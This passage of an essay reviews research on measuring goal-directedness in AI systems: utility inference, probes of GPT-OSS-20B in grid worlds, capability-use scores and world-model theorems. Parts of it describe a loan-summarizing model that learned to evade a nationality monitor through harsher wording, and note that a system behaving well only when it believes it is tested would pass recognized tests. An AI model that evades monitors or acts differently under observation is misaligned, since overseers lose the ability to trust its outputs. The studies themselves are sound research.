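Even when the list of candidate goals is sensible, the highest-scoring goal may be the wrong one. In a simulated grid with a cliff, researchers gradually enlarged the area that counted as the goal and calculated the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, because many policies reach a large target. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the area,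 so a utility function that rewarded reaching only that part predicted it well. An experimenter could test whether the goal was the whole area or only the nearest part by blocking the nearest squares, recalculating the policy for the new grid, and checking whether it heads for the remaining goal squares.

### Changing the consequences

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes a definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. Testing for this requires changing what the actions do. Suppose an experimenter rebuilds the corridor so that the left exit leads around to the right end and the right exit to the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this. A mouse that wants the cheese will start using the opposite exit, but one with a fixed habit of walking toward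 the smell won't, even though both had perfect scores in the original corridor.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Hearing it whine again doesn't help to decide between these explanations. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned response.

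Smith and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about an AI system that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The system learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language. It might have planned to get around the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle it. One possible test is to tell the system that the monitor is off. If it still never mentions nationality, that would be some evidence for the reflex.

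### Separating effort from ability

A system can also miss a goal because it lacks the skill to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, whose team includes Rohin Shah, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R_c is what the model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means that the model did no better than chance. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

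One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 percent. To estimate R_c, the team asked the model only to find the height of one block, recorded its errors, and simulated which blocks it would choose if it made errors of the same size in the full task. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers average 17.5, and the model's towers average 16.5. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

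In other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while the program sometimes replaced their actions with random ones and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. The models ranked similarly across the tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

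Long conversations can also make models perform worse, so the team had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organize the whole task themselves, which suggests that length wasn't the main cause of their poor performance. A competing goal is harder to rule out. Companies may train models to keep their answers short, which could lead a model to stop measuring early so that it finishes quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A low score is evidence against full commitment to that goal, but the model could be pursuing another one very effectively.

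Some tests from 2026 have the same limitation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades how stable a system's goals are. At level 0, a system only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal, but others can easily redirect it. At level 2, it maintains the goal within a single context. But if an assistant's goal is to do whatever its user currently wants, that user should be able to redirect it easily. The tester therefore has to specify which goal the system is supposed to keep before counting a change of course as a failure.

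*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) looks for goals in the plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5 percent of its plans, compared with 3.1 percent for Claude, 1.4 percent for Kimi and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.1. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. Gemini probably wrote nearly all the plans that mention the objective, so the difference in territories gained may reflect how Gemini plays rather than any benefit of keeping the objective in mind. A model can also pursue victory without writing about it, so failing this test is weak evidence that it lacks the goal.

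### Rotated grids and useless keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by changing its environment and examining its internal activations. The model had to reach a goal square in grids that ranged from open floors to mazes. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls.

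The team then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the starting point and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder. A model that relied on a habit such as going right when unsure would do worse on some versions, which would have counted against the claim that it was pursuing the goal square. The team found no significant differences between the versions.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it always succeeded. But when the team removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken steps went toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, only one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. The goal of reaching the square doesn't predict this attraction. Arghal and colleagues suspect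 that the model associates keys with progress in games. A theorist could patch the theory by adding a preference for keys to the model's utility function, and the patch would be testable because it implies that keys will also attract the model in new grids.

A step that is wrong on the real grid could be right on the grid as the model represents it. To test this, the team trained probes, small networks that use the model's activations to predict what each square contains. The best probes were right about 70 percent of the time, and they located the model and the goal to within two squares on average. On the probes' maps, 82.5 percent of the model's steps were optimal, including 57.9 percent of the steps that were mistakes on the real grid.

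Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This conclusion requires the decoded maps to explain more mistakes than chance would, and chance could explain quite a few. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so even a randomly distorted map would make some mistakes look sensible. Comparing the decoded maps with randomly distorted ones would show how much of the 57.9 percent reflects the model's beliefs.

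Other probes predicted the model's next step correctly 66 percent of the time from activations recorded just after it had finished reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3 percent of the time from activations recorded before it reasoned, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the team replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. If the model were using the information where the probes had found it, its choices should have changed, but replacing activations there in a single layer had no effect. The choices changed only when the team replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about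 the grid's text is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't identify where the model represents its goal.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check for sub-goals. A second language model judges whether the sub-goal researchers read out of a model, or the text the model writes after an intervention, matches the intended sub-goal. A supposed sub-goal would fail the check if researchers could read it out but changing it did not change the text.

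### What an agent that can reach many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that sufficiently competent agents must encode a model of their environment. Their theorem concerns a deterministic agent that receives goals as instructions and can see the current state of its environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

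Anyone who can ask the agent what it would do can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for n = 51 and 0.011 for n = 5,001.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticking door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. We tell it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than six times. The door has a 65 percent chance of opening more than six times, so an optimal robot raises its right arm. If we change the limit to seven, the door has a 62 percent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot raises its left arm. Because the robot switches arms between six and seven, we can infer that the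 door opens about 70 percent of the time. The robot's choices encode this probability, even though an engineer might find no table of probabilities inside it.

The result requires long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its choices needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, their procedure worked better than the theorem guarantees. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

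*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two parts of every either-or goal could succeed at least half as often as the best agent without revealing anything about the door. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

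Richens and colleagues contrast their result with theorems that attribute a utility function and beliefs to any agent whose choices are consistent enough. Such an attribution may be possible even for an agent that acts at random, so it doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its environment. The new theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to reach goals that someone else picks. The twitching machine fails this requirement because it makes the same four movements whatever the instruction. Because the theorem relies on assigned goals, it can't identify what an agent wants when nobody has given it one. It also doesn't show that the agent plans with the model that its choices encode.

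### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well some formal model fits a system. They think it is inconsistent to adopt Dennett's approach, which allows several equally good interpretations of the same behavior, and then claim to have measured a property of the system itself.

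In a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about, and both have a MEG of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, which makes every mouse equally goal-directed toward cheese. But if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, a score of 0 means only that this maze provides none, and the experimenter can add cheese to get some.

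Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can put a yellow sponge in the maze, or feed the mouse first, and each change rules out some of these explanations. But finer distinctions always remain, so no finite series of tests will identify exactly one goal.

This shows that somebody has to decide which distinctions matter, but the result needn't depend on who is looking. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 if we ask about cheese and 0.69 if we ask about where it ends up. Two observers who ask the same question of the same data get the same number. Similarly, a passenger's speed is different relative to the train than to the track, but people can measure either objectively.

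The agent-device comparison is more subjective because it also depends on how plausible the observer found each description beforehand. Strong evidence can outweigh these initial beliefs. After watching the triangle circle for 25 steps, someone who initially thought an agent 1,000 times as likely as a device would conclude that a device was more than 200,000 times as likely. But more evidence won't settle a disagreement between two observers about whether circling can be a goal.

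Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They infer that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, so goals have no recognizable pattern. But running each network on examples of both tasks should show which one it had learned. If so, the weights contain the information in a form that these probes couldn't use. Probing was easier in the grid experiment because the probes read the activations of a single model as it ran.

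The criticism applies better to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). The paper compares how likely a policy is to arise from drawing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it with how likely it is to arise from drawing a policy at random. This is an ingenious way around the indicator utility, because the result depends on how many reward functions favor a policy, not on whether any does. In the earlier example, an agent reaches state A by going left, and B or C by going right. Going right is best for two thirds of the rankings of these states, while a random policy goes right half the time, so the ratio is 1.33 for going right and 0.67 for going left. An agent that wants A most therefore gets the lower score, even though it pursues its goal perfectly by going left.

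For language models, Xu and Rivera used a rougher substitute. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2 on math problems, training some on every token (a word or part of a word) of the text and others on a single random token. They regarded the single-token models as closer to having a distant goal. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations, and it still worked on models trained on a different set of problems. The classifier evidently detects a difference in training, but nobody has shown that the single-token models pursue goals more than the others do.

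Goal-directedness is also harder to measure when several agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This may make a score impossible to compute in practice, but Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that goal-directedness is absent. They recommend putting AI systems into realistic simulations and observing their behavior without attributing goals to them. They also accept that the existing measures can be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar claim for their own measure.

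### Predicting what happens next

The kinds of evidence in these studies differ in the range of situations they let us predict. We can use a mouse's record in an unchanged corridor to predict what it will do there tomorrow, but not what it will do if the exits lead somewhere else, because the cheese-seeking mouse and the mouse with the fixed habit have the same record.

Interventions support predictions about further changes of the same kind. After GPT-OSS-20B had coped with rotated grids and reflected grids, it was reasonable to expect it to cope with a grid that was both. But those results were no reason to expect that it would be drawn to useless keys. Experimenters also can't stage every situation they care about. An AI system that behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it will pass every test it recognizes.

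Internal evidence could cover such cases, because a researcher might read a system's goal before the system acts on it. But someone has to show that the reading is correct. Smith and colleagues argue that a deception detector needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that labeling them requires knowing how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. They think current language models may not have beliefs and goals definite enough for such labels to be right or wrong. For now, then, researchers need interventions to validate internal evidence.

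Researchers could compare all three kinds of evidence in the grid world by placing two goal squares in a new grid, telling the model that either will do, and predicting which one it will walk to. One prediction would come from its past routes, another from how it responded to earlier changes, and a third from probes of its activations before its first step. If the probes predicted the choice no better than the past routes did, there would be little reason to trust the probes in situations that nobody can set up.
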